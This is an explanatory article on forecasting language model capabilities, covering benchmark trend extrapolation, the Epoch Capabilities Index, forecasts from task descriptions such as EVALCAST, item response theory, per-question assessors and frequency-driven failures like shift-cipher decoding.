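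Each forecast depends on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and 62% with the best public harness. The researchers therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast for their own simple harness and a "high-elicitation" forecast that also used the best results on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best agents | Best agents reach 90% (95% interval) |
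|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | no forecast |

For RE-Bench they expected a score of 1 around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where several of the researchers worked, notes that some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative. Nearly all the models in the fit predated the spread of reasoning models.

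On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best agents seems to have been slightly too high instead. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025, about 6 points below the 87% forecast for January. That gap is within the back-test's error of 9.5 points. The forecast may have been too high because the high-elicitation data mixed different harnesses. If newer models also had better harnesses, the fitted curve would include some of the harnesses' gains in the models' trend and extrapolate them. The curve also assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%, although some SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions.

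Anthropic's result can't show whether the 54% forecast was right, because that forecast applies to one particular harness. Forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench are hard to check for the same reason, since results on both depend on how many attempts and how much time an agent gets. The RE-Bench scores in the fit came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Pimpale and colleagues didn't know the details of its harness. If a later model scored 10 points above one of these forecasts in a different set-up, the gap could come from the model or the set-up.

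### Extending the Capabilities Index to September 2026

The best score on the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, which allows a simpler check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models up to December 2025 and found that the slope rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an index value of 150, and GPT-6 Astra came out 1.07 years later, on 3 September 2026. At 15 points a year, the forecast for GPT-6 Astra is 150 + 1.07 × 15, or about 166. Epoch listed its value as 167 on the model's page.

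| Assumption | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Distance from 167 |
|---|---|---|
| No change since GPT-5 | 150 | 17 points |
| Slope before April 2024: 8 points a year | 159 | 8 points |
| Slope after April 2024: 15 points a year | 166 | 1 point |

This is less impressive than it looks, because only the last nine months test the slope, which already reflected the progress from August to December 2025. A stricter version starts from the best model in the data, Gemini 3 Pro, which had a value of 154.0 in November 2025, and also gives 166.

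A prediction error of 1 point is too small to interpret, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Between the edition with data to December 2025 and the September 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which reversed their order. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder from June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

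Epoch AI's own trend line also came close to Astra's score of 167. Epoch fitted the line to the record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. For that release date, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

Such a line predicts the value of the next record-setting model, not the best value available on a given day. At the end of August 2026, the line stood at about 165.2, while the highest value in Epoch's table was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. As a forecast of the best model available that week, the line was almost 3 points too high. Days later, Astra came out almost 2 points above the line. A forecast for a fixed date therefore also has to account for whether a developer will release a new leading model before then.

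To get a benchmark score, she puts the predicted index value into the benchmark's curve. With the slopes above, an index value of 165.3 corresponds to 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML. The ends of the prediction interval give 97% to 99.5% on ARC-AGI and 79% to 88% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI forecast is more precise only because the benchmark is nearly saturated, so almost any strong model's score would be consistent with it.

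### Which slope to use after a trend break

The choice of slope made a 7-point difference in this example, slightly more than the full width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5. A trend break is easy to see years later, but while it is happening a forecaster has only two or three unusually good models to go on, and their results could be due to chance.

In Epoch's data, extrapolating the old slope would have greatly underestimated GPT-5. The line for the best non-reasoning models, extended to August 2025, reaches about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a value of 138 implies a score of about 18%, while 150 implies 72%.

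Reasoning models are the main suspected cause of the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several types of curve by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures of AI capability, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In the September 2026 data, their line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was almost 5 points above the other, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

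This doesn't quite fit with a break in April 2024, five months before those models came out. The method may explain the gap, because Epoch required the two lines in the earlier analysis to meet. They couldn't show a sudden jump, and the closest fit would be a bend some months before it. The date is also imprecise, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The cause is still uncertain, partly because Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so anything else that sped up progress after that date would also raise the slope of the "reasoning" line.

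For a forecast of about a year, the evidence favours the slope since the break, because the next model will build on models like the newest ones. The older slope still serves as a pessimistic case, in which reasoning models were a one-time improvement whose gains run out. Over three years, slopes of 8 and 15 points a year give forecasts 21 points apart, and the data can't show which slope will hold. Epoch's 90% interval for the newer slope, 13 to 18 points a year, covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility of another break.

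Another break may already have begun. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR's estimate includes models that the company hadn't released. An outsider who fits a line to published scores would notice such a change only after those models came out.

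### What a single number leaves out

Even a correct forecast of general capability can give a bad forecast for one benchmark. GPT-6 Astra was within 2 points of Epoch's trend line, but it jumped to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). An average over 41 benchmarks can rise smoothly while single benchmarks jump, provided they jump at different times, so forecasters should expect larger errors on a single benchmark than on the index.

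Specialised models are a predictable exception. Epoch AI warns that a model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low index value, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 might have a mathematics value of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Someone forecasting that model's score on a new mathematics benchmark should start from 160.

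Published scores can also overstate a model's general capability, because developers may report only their best results or train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but not of training for the benchmarks. If a developer has trained for the benchmarks in the index, a forecast for an unfamiliar benchmark will tend to be too high.

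Indices can disagree about how two models compare. On the ECI, Astra was about 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. But the two performed about equally on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that the later GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was 3 points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. A forecaster can choose between indices by checking which one better predicted earlier results on benchmarks like the target.

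Every index also needs a supply of harder benchmarks. Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, the estimates for the best models depend on the few benchmarks that remain difficult. Forecasters also can't reliably estimate a new benchmark's difficulty or slope until some models have scored well above chance on it. Until then, they can't predict the next model's score on that benchmark, even with a precise forecast of the model's capability.

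## Predicting a score on a new kind of task

When no model has been tested on a benchmark, a forecaster can use only a description of it and models' results on other tasks.

### Learning from past results

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used 56,143 results from BIG-Bench to train programs that predict a model's score from its family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, had already predicted scores from experiment settings and done so better than human experts.

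The best programs explained over 95% of the variance in results that the researchers had set aside at random. The share of variance explained, R², compares a program's squared errors with those of a rule that always predicts the average score. A perfect program would reach 100%, and one no better than the rule would get 0%.

Random splits make prediction easy. If a test result is PaLM's score on a task with two worked examples in the prompt, the training data probably contain its scores on the same task with one and three examples, so the program only has to pick a number in between. Ye and colleagues therefore also held out larger blocks of results. The table shows how well their neural network did.

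| What the researchers held out | Variance explained | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single results, at random | 95% | 5.0 points |
| All results of a model family on a task | 89% | 7.4 points |
| All results of several families on a group of tasks | 86% | 8.4 points |

The decline looks mild partly because much of the variance comes from some tasks being easier than others for every model. In the hardest split, a rule that adds a model effect to a task effect still explained 62% of the variance. Within single tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.62, down from 0.82 with random splits.

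None of these splits contained a completely new task. Even in the hardest one, the training data included other model families' scores on the held-out tasks. The program also represented each task only as a label, so it had no basis for predicting scores on a task missing from the records. The 86% therefore measures how well past results predict a new model family's scores on familiar tasks.

### Predicting from the instruction alone

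Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024), in *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, trained language models to read a task's instruction and predict another model's score on the task. They used about 120 tasks in total.

Two small predictors did no better than always predicting the average score. For GPT-4's results under exact-match scoring, their root mean squared errors were 37.2 and 38.2 points, compared with 36.4 for the average. They had mostly learned to give about the same number for every task.

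A larger predictor with 13 billion parameters reduced the error to 22.4 points. Its advantage nearly disappeared under ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for wording shared with a reference answer, where its error was 22.1 points compared with 24.2 for the average. The predictor may have learned mainly which tasks call for a short, fixed answer, because a freely worded answer almost never matches the key exactly.

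### EVALCAST: forecasts by models that already know the field

About a hundred tasks are too few for a predictor to learn what makes tasks hard. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) instead used large language models that had been trained on much text about benchmarks. Its dataset, EVALCAST (PRECOG in an earlier version), contains 2,290 pairs of task descriptions and scores from 1,519 papers. All the scores are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

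A language model wrote each description from the paper that reported the score and the paper that introduced the dataset, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. The forecasting model then read the description, without seeing any test items, gave brief reasons and predicted a score from 0 to 100.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, 2023–2024 papers | Mean absolute error, 2025 papers | Correlation, both periods |
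|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.4 | 23.0 | none |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 | 0.30 and 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0.40 and 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 0.69 and 0.62 |

GPT-5's error was about a third lower than the error from always guessing the average score. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the baseline used the true average of the test scores, which no forecaster would know in advance. But the baseline also averages across accuracy, ROUGE and other metrics, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from fitting its predictions to the usual range of each metric.

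An average error of 15 points is too large for many decisions. A designer given a forecast of 80% can't tell whether the benchmark is nearly saturated or models still have plenty of room to improve on it.

Park and colleagues also asked seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning to each predict 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. The students' mean absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for predicting the average score every time. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same tasks. The students had two to three minutes per forecast and couldn't look anything up, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well experts could do with more time and references.

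### One description and its forecast

One of the study's examples uses word puzzles from a long-running radio show. The table condenses the description of the show's weekly challenges.

| Field | Description given to the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, without extended reasoning |
| Task | Find a word or short phrase that meets conditions on letters, sounds or well-known facts |
| Data | Weekly puzzles from the show's transcripts, without those that have very many valid answers |
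| Scoring | Correct if the reply contains every part of the stored answer; no partial credit |
| Difficulty | Written for adults with broad general knowledge, who may think for days; often needs several steps and a search through many candidates |
| Prompt | The puzzle alone, with one attempt and no tools |

For the weekly challenges, GPT-5 forecast 14% and GPT-4o scored 6%. For the easier puzzles that callers solve live on air within seconds, the forecast was 68% and the score was 65%. A designer who wanted a lasting benchmark could have used these forecasts to choose the weekly challenges before collecting any puzzles.

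Both errors are well below the study's average, so the example makes the method look more accurate than it is on average. The 8-point error is also more serious than it looks, because in log-odds, predicting 14% when the actual score is 6% is as large a mistake as predicting 72% when the actual score is 50%.

### Did GPT-5 remember the results?

GPT-5's training data might have included some of these papers, and the model might have memorized the scores. If so, its forecasts should be less accurate for papers published after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The 2025 papers came out after the cutoff, but the error rose by only 0.1 points.

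However, a 2025 paper may test GPT-4 on an older dataset whose earlier results GPT-5 had seen. The forecasts for datasets that the 2025 papers introduced are a stricter test, and their error was 15.1 points, compared with 14.7 for established datasets.

In September 2025, Park and colleagues also collected 79 results from 52 papers as they appeared and made forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score, and web search reduced GPT-5's error to 14.1. GPT-5 therefore seems to base its predictions mostly on the description.

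The researchers could not safely allow ordinary web search on the older papers because it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. Anyone who back-tests a forecaster with internet access has the same problem.

The descriptions may still leak scores in a subtler way, because the model that wrote them was given each score to find the right entry in a paper's results. Human checkers found no scores in a sample of 60 descriptions, but a model told that GPT-4o scored 6% may emphasize what makes the task hard. Such hints would improve forecasts for new papers as much as for old ones. Comparing these descriptions with ones written by someone who hadn't seen the scores would show how much the leak matters.

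### Ranking tasks instead of predicting exact scores

Someone choosing between two versions of a benchmark only needs to know which is harder. Suppose she forecasts scores of 60% and 45%, and the results are 78% and 61%. Both forecasts are more than 15 points too low, but their order is right because they are too low by similar amounts.

Park and colleagues tested this with pairs of results that shared a paper, dataset, model, scoring rule and prompting method and differed only in the subset of questions. GPT-5 ordered these pairs correctly much more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and did better when the two scores were further apart. Qwen3-32B's average error was only 4 to 5 points larger than GPT-5's, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

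In this test, GPT-5 forecast each score separately. Evidence from single questions and problems is mixed on whether it helps to ask a model which of two tasks is harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 658 reading questions, where comparing two at a time gave a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.40 and absolute ratings gave 0.18. On planning problems, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) found that pairwise comparison was the weaker method, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

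### Where the forecasts go wrong

Among the 2025 papers, GPT-5's error was lowest on multilingual tasks, at 12.0 points. In the other categories it ranged from 14.5 points for knowledge tasks to 15.8 for safety tasks, with mathematics and coding in between. EVALCAST has only 60 multilingual results, and the error on them may be lower because their scores are closer together. Safety tasks had the largest error but a higher correlation than knowledge tasks (0.74 against 0.68), which suggests that safety scores vary more.

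Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors on tasks scored by accuracy. In 35 of them, the description didn't make clear what score blind guessing would earn. This guessing rate is obvious for a four-option question but not for a task such as "mark every sentence that contains an error". The most common mistake, in 34 cases, was forecasting a score too close to the guessing rate.

In another 32 cases, the forecaster underestimated how errors build up over several steps. As with the tokens of an exact-match answer, the success rates multiply, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets ten in a row right about 60% of the time. In one EVALCAST task, GPT-4 had to turn a how-to guide into formal action definitions. It earned the point only if it got an action's parameters, preconditions and effects all right, and it scored 15.9%.

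In 22 of the 100 tasks, the forecaster wrongly assumed that a model's general ability would carry over. Another 13 contained adversarial or filtered items. If a designer keeps only questions that earlier models got wrong, scores will be lower than the subject matter suggests. These counts don't prove that such features cause large errors, because the researchers didn't count how often the same features occur among accurate forecasts.

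GPT-5's forecasts respond to changes in a task's design. Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options in 50 task descriptions, and in every case the forecast fell as the number of options increased. For a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 86% with five options and 70% with ten. The published score with ten is 72.6%. Fewer lucky guesses would explain only about 2 of the 16 points between the two forecasts. The rest depends on an assumption in GPT-5's forecasts that extra wrong options mislead GPT-4o. Nobody tested GPT-4o on both versions to check this.

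The forecaster's confidence ratings give some warning of its mistakes. In the September test, GPT-5 rated its confidence above 50% for 23 of the 79 results, and its average error on those 23 was 9.3 points.

### Forecasts for newer models

EVALCAST covers only two target models, which date from 2023 and 2024 and appear in many papers. Forecasters have much less information about a model released last month. GPT-5's prediction error was slightly larger for GPT-4o than for the older GPT-4 (15.2 points against 13.9), although the two models were evaluated on different tests.

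One workaround is to forecast GPT-4o's score and then adjust it for the newer model's greater capability, using the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. But this requires the benchmark's slope, which a description doesn't include. For a model 20 index points stronger than GPT-4o, the 14% forecast for the weekly puzzles becomes 45% with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 92% with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. Starting from the true score of 6%, the results are 24% and 81%.

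The forecasts cover only tasks that somebody considered worth publishing. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark that models already solve, so a forecaster can predict lower scores without understanding the task. Doing the same for draft benchmarks that haven't been filtered this way would make the forecasts less accurate. EVALCAST also excludes tasks with images.

Forecasts from an early plan would probably be worse, because a plan lacks details that finished papers contain, such as exact scoring rules. Even EVALCAST's descriptions lost some relevant information, and human checkers rated them 3.9 out of 5 for preserving detail.

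### Using questions without an answer key

Sometimes a task has questions but no answer key. Fu, Ye and colleagues, in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, trained a program that uses a model's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy on such tasks. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied a similar problem with 316 tasks based on tables of data. In a typical task, a model reads one person's survey answers and estimates the probability that the person has diabetes.

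They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best predictor of AUC was the spread of the model's probabilities across the rows. On the 31 main tasks, it explained about 60% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gives nearly the same probability to everyone probably hasn't extracted anything useful from the data.

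The models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description alone, were less reliable. They had some value for GPT-4o and almost none for the smaller models.

Ren and colleagues also found that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another task in the same dataset. The dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC, though this rose to 53% after they adjusted for the fact that some columns are hard for any method to predict. A firm that has checked a model's predictions of customers' income therefore still doesn't know how well the model will predict whether they'll move house.

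The spread is easy to calculate, but Ren and colleagues took the probabilities from the model's token-level output, which counts as grey-box access. Some tasks with a wide spread also had poor results, so they recommend using the spread to screen tasks and then testing the model on questions with known answers.

### Writing a description for a forecast

EVALCAST's fields and its largest errors suggest what a description should contain. Suppose a designer plans a benchmark in which a model must find the two contradictory clauses in a rental contract. "Tests legal reasoning on contracts" would give a forecaster very little to work with. A more useful description takes seven steps:

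1. Name the model and the harness, including tools, the number of attempts and whether the model reasons at length before answering.
2. State exactly what the model receives and must return. Here it receives a contract of 40 clauses and returns two clause numbers.
3. Give the scoring rule and calculate the guessing rate. Forty clauses form 780 pairs, so a blind guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If one clause of the pair earns half a point, the rate is higher.
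4. List the steps that depend on each other. The model may have to look up a defined term, apply it to two distant clauses and notice an exception in a third. Multiplying rough success rates for the steps guards against an overly high forecast.
5. Say where the items come from and how the designer selected them. Contradictions from real disputes may be harder to spot than planted ones, and removing every contract that an existing model solved lowers the expected score.
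6. Leave out the benchmark's name and any known results. For a back-test, someone who hasn't seen the scores should write the description.
7. Write a second version that changes one feature, such as 10 clauses instead of 40, and forecast both separately. The order of the two forecasts is likely to be more reliable than either number.

The designer should record each forecast, with a range, before testing any model. An average error of 15 points means many forecasts will miss by more, so a range that should almost always contain the result must be wider than 15 points either way. If she can query the model, a trial run on a few contracts will narrow the range.

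## Predicting which single questions a model will get right

Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular question needs a forecast that separates the questions it will solve from the ones it will fail. A forecast that the model will score 60% on a benchmark doesn't show which questions those are.

Most methods compare how capable the model is with how hard the question is. Anyone who can query a model can estimate its capability reasonably well. Estimating the difficulty of a question that no model has been asked before is much harder, and the methods differ most in how they do this.

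### Item response theory

Examiners use item response theory to analyse tests on which some questions are harder than others. Its formula for the probability of a correct answer is the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with single items in place of whole benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the slope, which examiners call the discrimination.

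If a model has an ability of 1 and an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, the log-odds of success are 1.5 × (1 − 0) = 1.5, a probability of 82%. With the same discrimination, the probability is 50% at a difficulty of 1. At a difficulty of 2, the log-odds are −1.5, a probability of 18%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of item, the model's expected score is 50%. Forecasting 50% for every item, using only that average, gives an expected Brier score of 0.25, while using the item difficulties lowers it to 0.18.

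A forecaster can place a new model on the scale by giving it items of known difficulty. Suppose four items have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model solves the two easier ones and fails the two harder ones. Because all four have the same discrimination, the best estimate of its ability is the value at which the formula predicts two correct answers. At θ = 0.5, the four probabilities are 90%, 68%, 32% and 10%, which add up to two. The model then has an 18% chance of solving a new item of difficulty 1.5.

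With only four answers, this ability estimate has a standard error of about 0.85, and the forecast for the new item ranges from 6% to 45% within one standard error either way. If the model solves half of 100 items spread over the same four difficulties, the standard error falls to 0.17 and the range narrows to between 15% and 22%.

### Placing a new model with 100 answers

The formula works only if the forecaster knows the item's difficulty, which she usually estimates from earlier models' answers to that item. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) point out in *100 instances is all you need* that this limits predictions to items that have an answer key and on which other models have already been tested. This excludes the people who most need a forecast, because their questions are new and they don't have the answers.

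They therefore used an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether a model will solve a question. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose about 100 reference questions and record which of them each older model solved.
2. Convert the text of every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.
3. Train the assessor on older models' results. For each pair of a model and a question, it receives the model's right and wrong answers on the reference questions and the embedding of the question to be predicted (or its similarity to each reference question).
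4. Have the new model answer the 100 reference questions, and use the assessor to predict its results on other questions.

The largest test used 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets. The researchers trained the assessor on OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and then predicted the results of four versions of GPT-4. On the kinds of question in the training data, an assessor given a GPT-4 version's answers to 100 reference questions made only slightly worse forecasts than one trained on that version's results on about 21,000 questions. Using more reference questions improved the forecasts little.

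Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing an informative set of 100 questions, such as grouping similar questions and taking one from each group, but a random set did about as well. A forecaster can therefore choose the questions at random, at least when the ones she wants to predict resemble the ones she draws from.

The method did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a solved question received a higher forecast than a failed one (0.5 for guessing). When they left all arithmetic questions out of the training data and tested the method on them, the AUC with randomly chosen reference questions fell below 0.4, so failed questions tended to receive higher forecasts than solved ones. On some other held-out kinds of reasoning, even the assessor with thousands of the new model's results did poorly.

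Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two explanations. Embeddings may not reflect what makes a question hard for a model, or language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar questions. If embeddings are the problem, a better description of each question should improve the forecasts.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. They wrote 18 rating scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions for every level. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and spatial reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get a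 4 for understanding other minds but a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two scales measure what can make a question harder without requiring more skill. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions that all have to be right are harder than one. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorized the answer. A separate number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

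GPT-4o used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the group's consensus. The ratings don't depend on how any model answered, so a forecaster can rate a question as soon as she writes it.

A model's ability profile uses the same scales. To measure Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues used the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science. They plotted the model's success rate at each level of difficulty and fitted an S-curve. The model's ability on this scale is 4.3, the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

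Unlike an average score, a model's ability should stay about the same if the mix of questions changes. The model solved 62% of the selected questions. If a designer added hundreds of copies of every level-5 question, that score would drop below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same. Adding new models doesn't shift the scale either, whereas in item response theory it can change the estimates for all the others.

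The profiles are less certain for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at level 5, and the best models still solved many of them. To complete the curves, they added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on that artificial point.

Comparing the two profiles gives a rough forecast. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low and its high third ability doesn't compensate. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models, using only a question's 18 demand ratings and its guessing number.

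They compared it with an assessor that used simple word embeddings and with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table shows the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| What the researchers held out | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions, at random | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
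| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on familiar benchmarks, but on new ones the embeddings became useless while the demand ratings kept most of their predictive power. This supports the first explanation for the earlier failures, that embeddings missed regularities that a better description of the questions could reveal.

The demand-based forecasts were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, their probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. AUC doesn't reflect this advantage, because it measures only how well the forecasts rank the questions.

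Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. When a model solves most questions at every level, the ratings do little to distinguish its successes from its failures. The problem would be worse for the much stronger models of 2026, so anyone using the method today needs harder questions and scales that go beyond level 5.

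The AUC values may also overstate how well the method works within a single benchmark. The 20 benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so an assessor could score well above 0.5 just by recognizing that date arithmetic is easier than olympiad mathematics, which doesn't help a forecaster choose among questions of the same type. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a single average for all questions, which has an AUC of 0.5 by definition. A fairer baseline would use the average score of each question's own benchmark.

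### How many questions a user can safely accept

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) tested assessors within a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They also proposed the predictably valid region, a measure closer to what a user needs than AUC. The user chooses the highest error rate she can tolerate and gives the model only the questions it is forecast to be most likely to get right. The region is the largest share of questions she can give it without exceeding that rate.

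Suppose a user tolerates 10% errors and has 100 questions. Model A would solve 70 of them, but its assessor is poor at predicting which ones. Model A solves 36 of the 40 questions with the highest forecasts, and accepting any more would push the error rate over 10%. Model B would solve only 60, but it solves 45 of the 50 with the highest forecasts. Model A's region is therefore 40% and Model B's is 50%, so the user can safely give more questions to the less accurate model.

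The researchers paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, giving 492 pairs. The assessors used several kinds of embedding and had no access to the models' answers. Most pairs had an AUC close to 0.5, and the best came near 0.7. These scores are well below the 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues reported, probably because the embeddings described the questions poorly and all the questions came from one benchmark.

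When up to 20% errors were allowed, the best pairs still had a fairly large region, but this required little skill from the assessor because the best model already solved about 75% of the questions. At 10%, the region shrank drastically. When the researchers required more than 95% accuracy, it was close to zero for every pair, so the assessors would have approved almost no questions.

They also looked at the worst mistakes made by the assessor for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the test. The questions it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would solve were short and mostly looked simple. Those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would fail were very long, and many were about law or engineering. A person would probably have made the same mistakes, because length and specialist vocabulary make exam questions look hard.

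Here too, the forecasts were worse on a different benchmark. Assessors trained on MMLU-Pro had smaller predictably valid regions on BIG-Bench Hard, the harder part of BIG-Bench, and different pairs performed best. The best pair on one benchmark may therefore be the wrong choice for a user's own questions.

### Deriving failures from the training goal

An assessor needs thousands of past results. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead used the way developers train language models to work out which questions should be hard. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of internet text, so the model should be sensitive to how common a piece of text is. They predicted that this sensitivity would persist in tasks with only one right answer, where it can only reduce accuracy.

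They derived three predictions from this. A model should do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally complex. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is too.

Bayes' rule, which combines prior odds with new evidence, gives a reason to expect that how common an answer is will affect whether a model gets it right. Suppose a model is decoding a secret message and there are two possible readings. The letters favour the correct reading by 5 to 1, but the wrong one is a sentence 20 times as common in ordinary text, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for the wrong reading. A program that followed the decoding rule exactly would ignore how common each sentence is, but training a model to predict text strongly encourages it to take this into account.

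The main test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. The table lists three other tests of GPT-4.

| Task | What varied | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
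|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | task variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message by shifting 13 letters | input | 21% | 11% |

In log-odds, the two gaps that come from the answer are 1.9 and 3.4, while the gap from the task variant is 0.9 and the gap from the input is 0.8. These figures come from different tasks, but they fit the prediction that the answer's likelihood matters more than the input's.

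The mistakes also fit the explanation. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, because people often use it to hide spoilers and jokes. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English with a similar beginning, so a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt it.

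The same happens with numbers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers changed the rule to multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no common use, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in a shorter version of the paper, published in the journal PNAS in 2024, and found the same kinds of effect. These effects are therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training.

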